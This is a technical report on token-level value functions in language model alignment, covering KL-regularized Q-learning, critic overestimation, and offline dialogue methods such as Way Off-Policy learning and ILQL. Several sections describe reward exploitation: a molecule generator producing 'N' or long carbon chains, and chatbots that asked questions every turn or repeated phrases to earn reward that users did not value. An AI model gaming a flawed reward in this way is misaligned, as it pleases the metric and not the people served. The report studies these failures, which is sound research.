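# Token-level value functions in language model alignment and how they are exploited

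## Text generation as a sequence of decisions, and why learned values go wrong

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampler draws one, and the process repeats with the longer text. Developers first train the model to predict the next token of existing text, then fine-tune it to give answers that people prefer, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a separate network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

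Reward models usually score finished answers, but a 200-token answer results from 200 separate choices. Given an unfinished text and a candidate next token, a token-level value function estimates how well the finished text will score. Developers use such functions to train language models, and also to steer a model without changing its weights, by raising the probability of tokens with high estimated value. In both uses, the value function is a trained network that makes errors, so any procedure that searches for high estimates will find overestimated tokens along with good ones. Value exploitation occurs when a policy or decoder gains predicted value by choosing these overestimated tokens.

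### The token-level decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a series of decisions in which an agent in some state takes an action, may receive a reward, and moves to a new state. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna et al., 2024) applies this framework to text generation. The state is the prompt plus every token written so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token added. An end-of-text token ends the episode. Suppose the prompt is "Is the museum open on Mondays?" and the model has written "No, it is". That whole text is the state, "closed" is one possible action, and taking it leads to the state ending in "No, it is closed". The new state is less predictable when someone or something else writes part of the text, such as a human partner in a conversation or a tool that returns search results.

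The action space is large by the standards of reinforcement learning. The chat models in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) had a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens, and so 20,000 possible actions in every state.

A **policy**, here a language model, gives a probability to each possible next token. After "No, it is", it might give 0.7 to "closed", 0.2 to "shut" and 0.1 to "open", though a real model would also spread a little probability over thousands of other tokens. The **reference policy**, π_ref, is the model that a trained or steered policy must stay close to, usually the model before this stage of tuning.

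The model receives its **reward** at the end of the text. "No, it is closed on Mondays." might earn 1 and "No, it is open." might earn 0, while the individual tokens "No" and "it" earn nothing. Reinforcement learning often shrinks later rewards using a discount factor γ below 1. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that RLHF implementations usually set γ = 1, so a reward at the last token counts in full toward the value of the first.

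The **Q-value** Q(s,a) is the expected future reward after choosing token a in state s. If 90% of the answers that continue from "closed" earn the reward, then Q("No, it is", "closed") = 0.9. Suppose the Q-values of "shut" and "open" are 0.8 and 0.1. The **state value** V(s) is the expected future reward from state s before a token is chosen. The policy chooses "closed", "shut" and "open" with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so V(s) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.80. The **advantage** is Q(s,a) minus V(s), which is +0.1 for "closed" and −0.7 for "open".

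Nobody knows these numbers in advance, so developers train a **critic**, a network that predicts Q or V. If the critic outputs 0.75 for "No, it is", its error is 0.05. In **offline reinforcement learning**, the critic learns from a fixed set of recorded data, and the learner cannot try new actions to see how they score. If a museum's 10,000 logged chats never continue "No, it is" with "shuttered", that token is out of support in that state, and the critic's value for it is a guess.

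**Bootstrapping** means training a value estimate to match another value estimate, the one for the next step. The learner moves Q("No, it is", "closed") towards its current estimate of V("No, it is closed") without waiting for the final reward. If that estimate is 0.95, the training target is 0.95, even if the estimate is wrong. The alternative is a sampled-continuation estimate, which finishes the text a hundred times and averages the scores.

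### The Bellman equation with a hard maximum

The values so far belong to a fixed policy. To find the best policy, reinforcement learning uses the Bellman optimality equation, in which s' is the state that follows s once token a is in place:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ max_a' Q(s',a')

The value of a token is its immediate reward plus the value of the best next token, multiplied by a discount factor γ. Q-learning computes this sum from its current estimates and trains the token's estimated value to match it. When the only reward comes at the end of the text and γ = 1, the value of each token before the last is just the largest value among the possible next tokens. Training therefore carries values back from the final score to the prompt, one token at a time.

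The policy that goes with this equation always takes the highest-valued token. This works badly for text because it discards the variety of ordinary language and depends entirely on the value estimates being right. Developers therefore penalize the policy for moving away from the reference policy.

### Adding a price on divergence

The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At a state s it is the sum over tokens of π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)). It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts probability on tokens that are unlikely under π_ref. For a prompt x and a complete response y with final score R(x,y), the training objective is "reward minus β times KL divergence":

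maximize E[R(x,y)] − β KL(π(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x))

The KL weight β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. This objective treats the whole response as a single action. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the token-level view and points out that the two agree when γ = 1. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the divergence over responses equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. The penalty can therefore be applied at each token.

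The solution comes from working backwards from the end of the text. Suppose that V(s') is already known for every state one token further on, where V now means the best attainable reward minus the charges still to come. Then Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), with V = 0 once the text has ended. What remains at state s is to choose the distribution π that maximizes

J(π) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a) − β Σ_a π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))

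under the condition that the probabilities sum to one. A Lagrange multiplier λ takes care of the condition. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(a|s) to zero gives

Q(s,a) − β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) − β − λ = 0

and therefore

π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − β − λ)/β)

The quantity β + λ is the same for every token in the state. Only one value of it makes the probabilities sum to one, and that value is V(s):

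V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β)

π_opt(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β)

Substituting π_opt into J gives V(s), because the log-ratio equals (Q − V)/β and the penalty therefore cancels every other term. The normalizing constant is thus the best attainable value, which the backward recursion uses for the preceding token. Brown and colleagues give this derivation in an appendix. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015) derived the same formulas a decade earlier in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, using costs instead of rewards. Dialogue researchers call the approach KL-control. Direct preference optimization, which tunes a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, is based on the same optimum.

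Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, states a useful companion result. For any policy π whatever,

J(π) = V(s) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt)

Replacing Q(s,a) in J with V(s) + β log(π_opt(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) shows that any policy falls short of π_opt by exactly β times its KL divergence from π_opt. Since that divergence is positive for every policy other than π_opt, π_opt is the unique best policy.

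In the museum example, suppose the policy above is π_ref and β = 0.1. The formulas raise the probability of "closed" from 0.70 to about 0.90, lower that of "shut" from 0.20 to about 0.10, and reduce that of "open" to almost zero. V is about 0.87, between the plain average of 0.80 and the maximum of 0.90. With a very large β, V would be close to the average and the policy would barely change. As β shrinks towards zero, V approaches the highest value among the tokens that π_ref allows.

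One consequence is easy to miss. Unrolling the recursion to the end of the text gives

exp(V(s)/β) = average of exp(R(x,y)/β) over completions of s drawn from π_ref

which is not the average reward. Take an unfinished answer that ends with reward 1 half the time and 0 the other half. Its average reward is 0.5, but its KL-regularized value is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.93 at β = 0.1, because the optimal policy would steer towards the good endings. Critics in the literature estimate sometimes one quantity and sometimes the other. Zhang works with the plain average under the policy that generated the data, and shows that tilting each token by advantages of that sort does not, in general, produce the same policy as tilting whole responses by their reward.

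Notation varies too. Rafailov and colleagues fold the term β log π_ref(a|s) into Q, so π_ref disappears from their formulas for V and the policy. Brown and colleagues write τ for the KL weight. In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022), β multiplies the advantage during decoding, so it is a guidance strength and corresponds to one over the KL weight.

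### Why a maximum over noisy estimates is too high

Even if a critic's errors average zero for each token, its largest estimate is still too high on average, because the maximum favours tokens whose errors happen to be positive. Fox and colleagues compare this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overrated the prize. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) defines overestimation as Q(s,a) exceeding the true value of the policy that acts greedily on Q.

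Suppose a state has 20,000 equally good tokens, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. By the author's own calculation, the expected maximum of these errors is about 4.0, so a hard maximum overestimates the state's value by about four standard deviations on average.

With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the formula for the KL-regularized value V averages exp(error) over the vocabulary and takes the logarithm. For normal errors with variance σ², the overestimate is σ²/(2β), or 0.5 when σ² = 1. This is much smaller than the hard maximum's 4.0, which agrees with the argument of Jaques and colleagues that a soft maximum leads to less overestimation.

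Tilting a normal distribution by exp(error/β) moves its mean by σ²/β, so the policy that is optimal under the critic picks tokens whose average error is 1. V is only 0.5 too high because the KL penalty of 0.5 offsets half of that error. By Zhang's identity, the tilted policy's true KL-regularized value is 0.5 below that of π_ref, which is the best policy because all tokens are equally good. Halving β to 0.5 doubles both the overestimate of V, to 1.0, and the average error of the chosen tokens, to 2.0.

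When tokens differ in quality, the noise reduces the reward actually obtained. If 100 of the 20,000 tokens are better than the rest by 1, the same size as the noise, the hard maximum picks a worse token about 85% of the time, because there are so many more of them that could be overestimated by chance. According to Fox and colleagues, the loss is greatest when the gap in quality is similar in size to the noise. If the gap is much larger, the choice is easy, and if it is much smaller, a wrong choice hardly matters.

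The figures of 4.0 and 0.5 assume independent errors and are not forecasts for any particular critic. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, simulated the hard maximum with independent standard normal errors and found a bias that grew with the number of actions. They also proved a lower bound that doesn't require independence. If m actions are equally good and their errors sum to zero with mean square C, the maximum is too high by at least the square root of C/(m − 1). With 20,000 tokens and C = 1, this minimum is only 0.007, and it is reached only in the odd case where one token is underrated by about 141 and all the others are overrated by 0.007. Real critics fall somewhere between these extremes. A single network produces all the values, so its errors are correlated across similar tokens, and an error common to every token shifts V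 without changing the choice among them.

### How bootstrapping adds the errors up

A critic that learns by bootstrapping copies the overestimate of one state into the target for the state before it. To extend the one-step calculation to a text of 30 tokens with γ = 1, suppose that every Q-value equals its bootstrapped target plus a new error of standard deviation 1, independent across tokens and states. With a hard maximum, each step adds about 4.0, so the value of the prompt is about 30 × 4.0 = 120 too high. This sum ignores the spread among the values of the successor states, which would raise it somewhat. With the KL-regularized value at β = 1, each step adds 0.5, for a total of 15. The policy also incurs a KL penalty of 0.5 at each token and gains nothing in return, so its true value is 15 below that of the reference policy, and its estimated value is 30 above its true value.

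Discounting would shrink errors from later tokens, but with γ = 1 an error at token 30 reaches the prompt at full size. Errors at different steps may also not be independent, because a network that generalizes across states may repeat the same error at many steps or smooth it away. A critic trained directly on final rewards avoids this accumulation, since each estimate has only its own error, but it learns the value of the policy that generated the data, not that of the best policy.

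Overestimation also occurs in trained systems. Van Hasselt and colleagues studied DQN, a Q-learning system with a deep network, on Atari video games. They compared its value estimates with the rewards that its final policies actually collected. In the six games they plotted, the estimates ended consistently higher, in some cases vastly, and scores dropped when the overestimation began. Their fix, Double DQN, chooses the action with one set of weights and evaluates it with another, so an error that makes an action look attractive does not also inflate its value. The estimates became more accurate and the scores improved. This is good evidence that overestimation harms policies, although an Atari game offers only a handful of actions and a language model has tens of thousands.

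The Atari systems could also correct overestimates by acting, which offline learners cannot do. An overestimated state attracts visits, and the visits correct the estimate, in what Fox and colleagues describe as a self-correcting loop. Jaques and colleagues explain that when the data are fixed, the maximum still drives the model towards regions with little or no data, but the model collects no new data to refine its estimates there. Snell and colleagues respond by restricting the maximum in the Bellman equation to tokens that the policy behind the data could have produced.

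The uniform example also leaves out that errors are likely to be larger for out-of-support tokens than for common ones. The factor π_ref(a|s) in the KL-regularized optimum reduces the effect of these errors, but by the formula for π_opt, a token that π_ref almost never produces can still dominate once its error exceeds roughly β log(1/π_ref(a|s)). In another calculation made for this report, one token has a reference probability of one in a million and an error of +10, and all other errors are zero. The optimal policy picks that token about 2% of the time at β = 1 and 99.8% of the time at β = 0.5, so the choice of KL weight or guidance strength matters a great deal.

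### Value error and reward flaw

A value error is a gap between the critic's estimate and the reward the policy would collect. A reward flaw is a gap between the reward and what people wanted, which is the problem Lambert points to in calling the reward signal a proxy at best. Finishing a text many times and averaging the scores exposes a value error but not a reward flaw, because a critic can predict a bad reward perfectly. Several experiments on token-level values report only that text got worse as optimization went on, which could result from either fault or both.

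## 2016 to 2020: KL-control and dialogue models trained on recorded chats

### A critic for machine translation

In *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016) trained a network to put a value on each possible next word of an unfinished German-to-English translation. The policy, called the actor, is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one element at a time. The reward is BLEU, which scores a translation by how many short word sequences it shares with a human reference translation. The critic is a second recurrent network that outputs a Q-value for each of the 22,822 words in the English vocabulary at every position. It also receives the reference translation as input, which is possible because the critic is needed only during training.

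The critic learns by bootstrapping. Its target is the reward at the current step plus the average of the next state's Q-values, weighted by the actor's probabilities. This average doesn't pick out the highest value as a hard maximum does, but overestimates can still affect the actor's update, which uses the Q-value of every word in the vocabulary. The critic's training corrects only the value of the word that the actor sampled, so a word that the actor almost never samples keeps whatever value the network happens to give it.

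Bahdanau and colleagues did have to penalize these values. They found that the critic sometimes gave very high values to words with very low probability under the actor. Left alone, such values bias the actor's updates and can make training diverge. At each position they added a penalty to the critic's training loss:

C = Σ_a (Q(s,a) − mean of Q(s,·) over the vocabulary)²

The penalty, multiplied by a small coefficient, pulls every value towards the average for that position. Data on sampled words counteract this pull, so the critic can still learn that some of them are good. Rare words have almost no data, so their values end up near the average.

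Bahdanau and colleagues describe this shrinkage as necessary for convergence, but their ablation supports a slightly weaker claim. The model still learned without the penalty, though its best validation BLEU in the first ten epochs was 20.55, against 23.16 with it. That loss of 2.6 points is about as large as the 2.3 points that actor-critic training gained over ordinary next-word training on the test set. Any coefficient from one in a million to one in a thousand worked about equally well. The penalty didn't remove the problem entirely, as the critic could still predict high scores for irrelevant rare words.

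In the same ablation, training the critic without bootstrapping lowered validation BLEU to 16.36. Bootstrapping from a target network, a copy of the critic, that changed as fast as the critic lowered it to 8.14. Bootstrapping helped here because the score of a single sampled translation is a very noisy target, but it depended on the target network changing slowly.

### Sequence Tutor and the pre-trained model as a reference

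The variance penalty treats all rarely sampled words alike, whether or not they would fit the sentence. A pre-trained model has much better information about which tokens are plausible, and Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, used it to bring KL-control to neural sequence models. Their first tokens were musical notes. They trained a recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs, froze one copy as the reference policy, and trained another copy with reinforcement learning to follow rules of music theory, such as staying in key. The training objective was

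maximize E[R]/c − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Multiplying by c gives the KL-regularized objective from the previous section, so c is the KL weight β.

They compared three learning rules. The simplest adds log π_ref(a|s) to the reward and runs ordinary Q-learning with a hard maximum. This rewards plausible notes but leaves out the part of the KL penalty that favours variety, so its optimal policy always plays the same note in a given state. G-learning stores the task value separately and multiplies by the reference probabilities when choosing a note, while Ψ-learning includes log π_ref in the stored value. G-learning and Ψ-learning have the same optimum in theory, but after training, 28.7% of the notes from G-learning were out of key, against 0.6% from Ψ-learning.

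Without the KL penalty, a model trained only on the music rules drifted until the frozen pre-trained network gave its notes an average log-probability of −3.65. That corresponds to a probability of about one in 38, the same as picking uniformly at random from the 38 possible actions. The three KL-control variants stayed closer to the pre-trained network. In 192 ratings, online workers scored melodies from all three above those of the pre-trained network. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63% to almost nothing.

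A second experiment generated molecules as strings of characters, with rewards for valid and drug-like chemistry. The policy exploited flaws in the reward despite the KL penalty, repeatedly generating the single-atom molecule "N" or long chains of carbon atoms ("CCCCC..."), which score unrealistically high on one of the measures. Jaques and colleagues then added penalties for very short strings and long carbon runs. The final model still leaned towards simple molecules. The share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, but the score on a general measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. Carbon is very common in the training data, so long carbon chains are likely under the reference policy, and the KL penalty does little to prevent bad outputs that the reference policy makes likely.

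### Way Off-Policy learning, step by step

Sequence Tutor's policy generated its own melodies during training, so it could correct an overestimate of a note's value by playing that note. A model trained on recorded chats cannot do this. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed how much this matters using a simulated hopping robot. They trained two agents simultaneously with the same algorithm and data, but only one controlled the robot. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. When trained only on an expert's recordings, an agent soon preferred actions the expert never took, because the network had extrapolated high values for them. Fujimoto and colleagues call this extrapolation error.

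In their 2019 work on dialogue, Jaques and colleagues faced the same fault. Their method, Way Off-Policy, has five parts.

The reference policy is a dialogue model trained on ordinary conversations before any reinforcement learning. The Q-network and its slowly updated target copy both start from this model's weights. One tested variant averages the probabilities of several dialogue models to get a broader reference.

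The KL-regularized objective is the Sequence Tutor objective with c = 2. Its reference term, log π_ref(a|s), lowers the value of any token to which the dialogue model assigns low probability. The recorded chats contain the least data about these tokens.

**The Ψ-learning update.** The network learns one number per token that combines reward and plausibility:

Ψ(s,a) = r(s,a)/c + log π_ref(a|s) + γ log Σ_a' exp(Ψ(s',a'))

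The policy gives each token a probability proportional to exp(Ψ(s,a)), where Ψ(s,a) = Q(s,a)/c + log π_ref(a|s). The log of the sum of these exponentials over all tokens equals the KL-regularized state value divided by c, and this soft maximum replaces the hard maximum. In the museum example with c = 0.1, "closed" has Ψ = 9 + log 0.7 = 8.64, "shut" has 6.39 and "open" has −1.30. The log of the summed exponentials is 8.74, and multiplying it by 0.1 gives the state value of 0.87.

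Jaques and colleagues use dropout to make the target value pessimistic. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units, so running the same input several times gives slightly different outputs. They run the target network five times and take the lowest estimate, which lowers the target more when the estimates vary a lot between runs. A more common method takes the smaller value from two separate Q-networks, but two networks that start from the same pre-trained weights would not be independent.

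Taking the lowest of five dropout runs can correct only part of the overestimate. If the outputs are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, far less than the overestimate of 4.0 calculated earlier for a hard maximum over 20,000 tokens. Dropout also can't detect an error that all five runs share.

While the model is writing a message, the next state is the same message with one more token. After the last token, the method appends the human's reply to the conversation, feeds the longer text to the target network, and backs up the network's values for the first token of the model's next message. The state value can therefore reflect how people tend to respond, at least to the messages in the recorded chats.

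The discount factor was 0.5, far below the usual 1 in RLHF. If the discount applies at every token, as the equations are written, a reward at the end of a message counts for only about a thousandth of its size ten tokens earlier. Strong discounting also limits how much errors accumulate. With the earlier example's overestimate of 4.0 per step, the total approaches 8 instead of 120. The failures in the experiment below therefore probably come more from bad values for particular tokens than from errors accumulated over many steps.

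### The chat experiment

Jaques and colleagues put more than 40 dialogue models with different architectures and training data online and let people chat with them. They collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a model's response. The reward was a weighted sum of seven measures with similar weights, including the user's sentiment, laughter (the number of times the user typed "ha"), how many words the user wrote, and whether the bot asked a question. The question measure gave 0.5 for a question word and 0.5 for a question mark.

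The researchers then trained several bots on these recordings and put them online. They recruited 90 people, who gave 718 ratings after chatting with each bot for at least three turns. Raters scored quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7, so a bot's total could range from 5 to 35.

KL-control with Ψ-learning scored 14.67, compared with 11.91 for plain Q-learning on the recordings (Batch Q) and 10.58 for a discrete version of Batch-Constrained Q-learning (BCQ). As a group, the KL-control bots had a statistically significant advantage. The evidence for the other parts of the method is weaker. KL-control with a hard maximum scored 13.98, well within the margin of error of the Ψ-learning bot, and the bot with the averaged reference policy scored 14.44. Adding the dropout minimum to Batch Q lowered its total slightly, to 11.07. Most of the improvement seems to have come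 from the reference policy. Snell and colleagues later compared their own offline method with Ψ-learning.

Jaques and colleagues also compared their bots with the pre-trained dialogue model and reported the result in a footnote. Their bots elicited more reward from users, but raters did not think they were better. The researchers attribute this to rewards that don't fully capture what makes a conversation good.

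### Two bots that failed for different reasons

The Batch Q bot asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens. One reply contained "where did you say to me?", and others repeated phrases such as "you are so good". Asking questions earned reward even though the users were not enjoying the conversation, so this part of the failure came from the reward function.

The length of the replies is harder to explain this way. The formula rewarded the number of words the user wrote and the number of turns in the conversation, but had no term for the length of the bot's own messages. A longer message is more likely to contain a question word and a question mark, which may be the whole explanation. But replies would also get longer if the critic overestimated the value of continuing a sentence instead of ending it. Comparing the critic's predictions with the rewards the bot later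 received could distinguish between these explanations, but Jaques and colleagues report no such comparison.

Discrete BCQ, a version of BCQ adapted for chat, failed on ordinary language. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup designed the original BCQ for continuous actions, such as a robot's joint movements. It trains a model of the recorded actions, samples a few candidates from it, and takes the candidate with the highest Q-value. A learned adjustment can shift each candidate slightly. The chat version samples candidate tokens from the pre-trained dialogue model and drops the adjustment, because tokens are discrete and can't be shifted slightly.

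The bot's output was close to random. It had the lowest fluency score of any bot, 1.87, and a diversity score of 3.13, higher than the Ψ-learning bot's 2.82. Jaques and colleagues explain that its Q-network contains no reference term, so Q-learning pulled the network away from ordinary language and made its values for plausible sentences unrealistic, and so the bot picked the wrong tokens from a reasonable set of candidates.

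Sampling candidates can let this happen. Suppose that in some state the dialogue model gives odd words a combined probability of 10%, though each one is unlikely. Ten samples will include at least one odd word about 65% of the time. If the Q-network overrates odd words, the bot will choose one most of the time in such a state, although the dialogue model would do so only 10% of the time. Drawing more candidates makes an odd choice even more likely.

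This was a poor test of restricting the choice of actions in general. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, call the chat version a naive variant and propose a method that divides each action's probability by that of the most likely action, excludes actions whose ratio is below a threshold, and picks the remaining action with the highest Q-value. With a threshold of 0.2, the museum example would allow "closed" and "shut" but exclude "open", whose ratio is 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14, however high its Q-value was. The same restriction applies to the maximum in the training target, so excluded actions can't inflate earlier values either. The method becomes ordinary Q-learning at a threshold of 0 and imitation of the data at a threshold of 1.

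On Atari games, with 10 million recorded steps from one partly trained agent, this version greatly outperformed KL-control. It also works without the learned adjustment, which Jaques and colleagues had suggested the chat bot may have failed for lack of. The Atari test doesn't settle which method is better for text. Atari has few actions, there were about 700 times as many recorded steps as chat pairs, and Fujimoto and colleagues had to estimate the reference policy from the game data, while a dialogue model comes with a strong one.

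### What the 2020 follow-up changed

Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, repeated the experiment with more data and a different reward. After filtering out profanity, one-character replies and invalid inputs, they had 45,179 pairs. To choose the reward, they computed 30 candidate measures and kept those that were higher for upvoted responses than for downvoted ones. Conversation length, part of the 2019 reward, was not among them. The new reward had eight terms, with 30% of the weight on avoiding repetition, both within a message and across the conversation. The KL weight, the discount and the five dropout runs stayed the same. Eighty people gave 600 ratings, after at least six turns with each bot.

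The follow-up also includes ratings for the pre-trained models, which quantify what the 2019 footnote described. The two columns below use different pre-trained models, so the ratings are best compared within each column.

| Bot | Total rating, 2019 bots | Total rating, 2020 bots |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained dialogue model | 18.59 | 16.03 |
| KL-control with Ψ-learning | 14.67 | 11.30 |
| KL-control with a hard maximum | 13.98 | 12.18 |
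| Batch Q | 11.91 | 8.70 |
| Batch Q with dropout minimum | 11.07 | 9.38 |
| Discrete BCQ | 10.58 | 10.17 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend about 1 to 2 points on either side. KL-control again beat the other offline methods, so the penalty reduced the damage from optimizing these rewards, but raters still preferred the model trained without reinforcement learning to every bot trained with it. KL-control approaches the reference policy as the KL weight grows, so a very large weight would have produced a better-rated bot than c = 2 did.

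The bots did get better at eliciting the user reactions that the reward measured. On a standardized score for positive reactions, the pre-trained model got −0.04, KL-control with a hard maximum got 0.10, and Ψ-learning got 0.25. The Ψ-learning bot drew the most positive reactions in the study but was rated below the hard-maximum bot, although their ratings are too close to separate. The reaction scores come from live conversations, not the critic's predictions, so the gain in reward was real and the drop in ratings points to a flaw in the reward.

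The KL-control bots fell furthest behind the pre-trained model on diversity, scoring 2.65 and 2.30 against its 4.05, and all the trained bots repeated themselves more than the pre-trained model did. Yet the reward penalized repetition, which a bot can control without the user's help. Jaques and colleagues suspect that with so little data the bots settled on a narrow range of conversations that had scored well in the recordings. If so, the bots failed to optimize the stated reward, although they may also have accepted some repetition in exchange for gains on other terms.

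Results from bots trained on one reward at a time give some support to the idea that mixing rewards was a problem. All eight scored between 12.05 and 15.48, above the 11.30 of the Ψ-learning bot trained with the same method on the combined reward. The bot rewarded only for avoiding repetition scored highest, and its 15.48 was statistically indistinguishable from the pre-trained model's 16.03. The bot trained on users' upvotes and downvotes scored 14.53 but did not earn more upvotes than the others, which Jaques and colleagues attributed to how rarely people voted.

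As a safeguard outside the algorithm, the researchers also saved each bot at three points in training, chatted with all three versions, and kept the one they liked best. They chose the reward weights by hand in a similar way, after trying three sets. The rated bots, including the Batch Q and discrete BCQ bots, had therefore already been screened for obvious failures.

The follow-up also tested Way Off-Policy on two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed arm. It varied the quality of the recordings and ran 50 trials of each condition. On the pole task, Way Off-Policy consistently beat Batch Q, imitation of the data, discrete BCQ and the agent that had made the recordings. Batch Q failed when the recordings came only from an expert, because they covered too few of the situations a learner might get into. These tasks have only two or three actions and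 the true reward is known, so the results show that the KL penalty helps against extrapolation error when the reward is sound.

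## 2022 to 2023: Implicit language Q-learning

Snell and colleagues proposed implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) in 2022. It computes its training targets only from the values of recorded tokens, whereas Way Off-Policy learning also uses the values of unrecorded tokens. ILQL uses the reference policy later, when the model generates text.

### Expectile regression

ILQL adapts implicit Q-learning, a method for simulated robots from Kostrikov, Nair and Levine's *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021). The ideal target would use the highest Q-value among the actions that the policy behind the data could have taken. Kostrikov and colleagues approximate that maximum without searching for it. They fit V(s) to the Q-values of the recorded actions, choosing V to minimize the average of

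|τ − 1(Q(s,a) < V(s))| · (Q(s,a) − V(s))²

The term 1(·) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. An action whose Q-value is above V therefore gets weight τ, and one whose Q-value is below V gets weight 1 − τ. The V that minimizes this loss is the τ-expectile of the Q-values. At τ = 0.5 it is their mean, and a larger τ moves it towards the highest Q-value among the recorded actions.

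Suppose a museum's logs are full of wrong answers. After "No, it is", the next word is "open" 70% of the time, "shut" 20% and "closed" 10%. The Q-values are still 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9.

| τ | V("No, it is") |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (the mean) | 0.32 |
| 0.7 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Highest recorded value | 0.90 |

The token "shuttered" never follows "No, it is" in these logs, so it has no effect on V at any τ, whatever Q-value the network gives it. Very rare tokens have almost no effect. The token in the earlier example, with a probability of one in a million and an error of +10, raises the KL-regularized value by about 3.1 at β = 0.5, but raises the expectile at τ = 0.9 by only 0.0001.

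Kostrikov and colleagues prove that, with exact Q-values, V never exceeds the best value achievable with actions in the data and approaches it as τ approaches 1. With noisy Q-values, an upper expectile overestimates the best value, but by less than a hard maximum does. In the earlier example of 20,000 equally good tokens with independent errors of standard deviation 1, the expectile is too high by 0.34 at τ = 0.7, 0.86 at τ = 0.9 and 1.7 at τ = 0.99, compared with 4.0 for the maximum. A high τ also makes the loss harder to optimize. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that setting τ too high cut implicit Q-learning's total return by 16.2%.

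### Training the values

Snell and colleagues used GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, for all three networks in ILQL. They fine-tuned one copy on the data in the ordinary way to serve as the reference policy. A second copy predicts values, with one output layer for V and two for Q. Each Q layer outputs values for every token in the vocabulary at once. The third copy is the target network, whose weights are a slowly updated average of the value network's weights.

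For a recorded sequence, the loss adds up two terms at each token:

(r(s,a) + γV(s') − Q(s,a))² + L_τ(Q_target(s,a) − V(s))

L_τ is the lopsided squared error above. V learns an upper expectile of Q, and Q learns the reward plus the next state's V, discounted by γ = 0.99.

Applying the lopsided error directly to Q, without V, fails when the environment is random, as Kostrikov and colleagues explain. In a guessing game, a poor question might happen to draw a very informative reply, and an upper expectile would then overestimate the question's value. Averaging over replies with an ordinary squared error, and taking the expectile only over the speaker's own choices, avoids this mistake.

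Q_target is the smaller of the two Q estimates. If their errors were independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the minimum would be, on average, only about 0.56 standard deviations below the mean. The gap is probably smaller than that, because the two output layers share a transformer and their errors are likely correlated.

### The cross-entropy term

The training targets never use an unrecorded token, but the decoder can still choose one. The reference policy assigns small probabilities even to extremely unlikely tokens, whose Q-values are unreliable. Snell and colleagues found that decoding could perform poorly for this reason. A decoder can deal with it by cutting off the reference policy's least likely tokens or lowering its temperature, which concentrates probability on the likely ones. They preferred to correct the Q-values during training by adding a cross-entropy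 loss with a weight α:

−α log( exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ_a' exp(Q(s,a')) )

This term comes from conservative Q-learning (CQL), a 2020 method that lowers the values of actions outside the data. The term treats the Q-values as a language model's scores for the next token. Each training step raises the value of the recorded token and lowers every other value, and the tokens with the highest current values are lowered most. An overrated token's value therefore drops quickly unless the token appears in the data.

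The correction also changes what Q means, because it shifts Q-values away from their targets. Take a single state with a fixed target for each token, and let p be the token's frequency in the data and q its share of the sum of exponentials. Setting the derivative of the combined loss to zero gives Q = target + (α/2)(1 − q/p). If p is greater than q, the token's Q-value ends up above its target, by as much as α/2. With α = 1, which Snell and colleagues used for their dialogue task, that is up to half the one-point penalty for a wasted turn. A token that never appears in the data at that state has no target, so only the downward push applies to it.

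### Decoding

The decoder multiplies the reference probabilities by a factor that depends on the advantage. With w for the guidance strength,

π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) exp(w (Q(s,a) − V(s)))

Equivalently, ILQL adds w(Q − V) to each token's logit, the score that a softmax turns into a probability. Developers can adjust the weight w during generation without retraining. V(s) is the same for every possible next token, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), which still treats ILQL as one of two popular offline approaches, gives one decoding rule that uses Q and another that uses Q − V, and both produce the same probabilities for the same Q-values.

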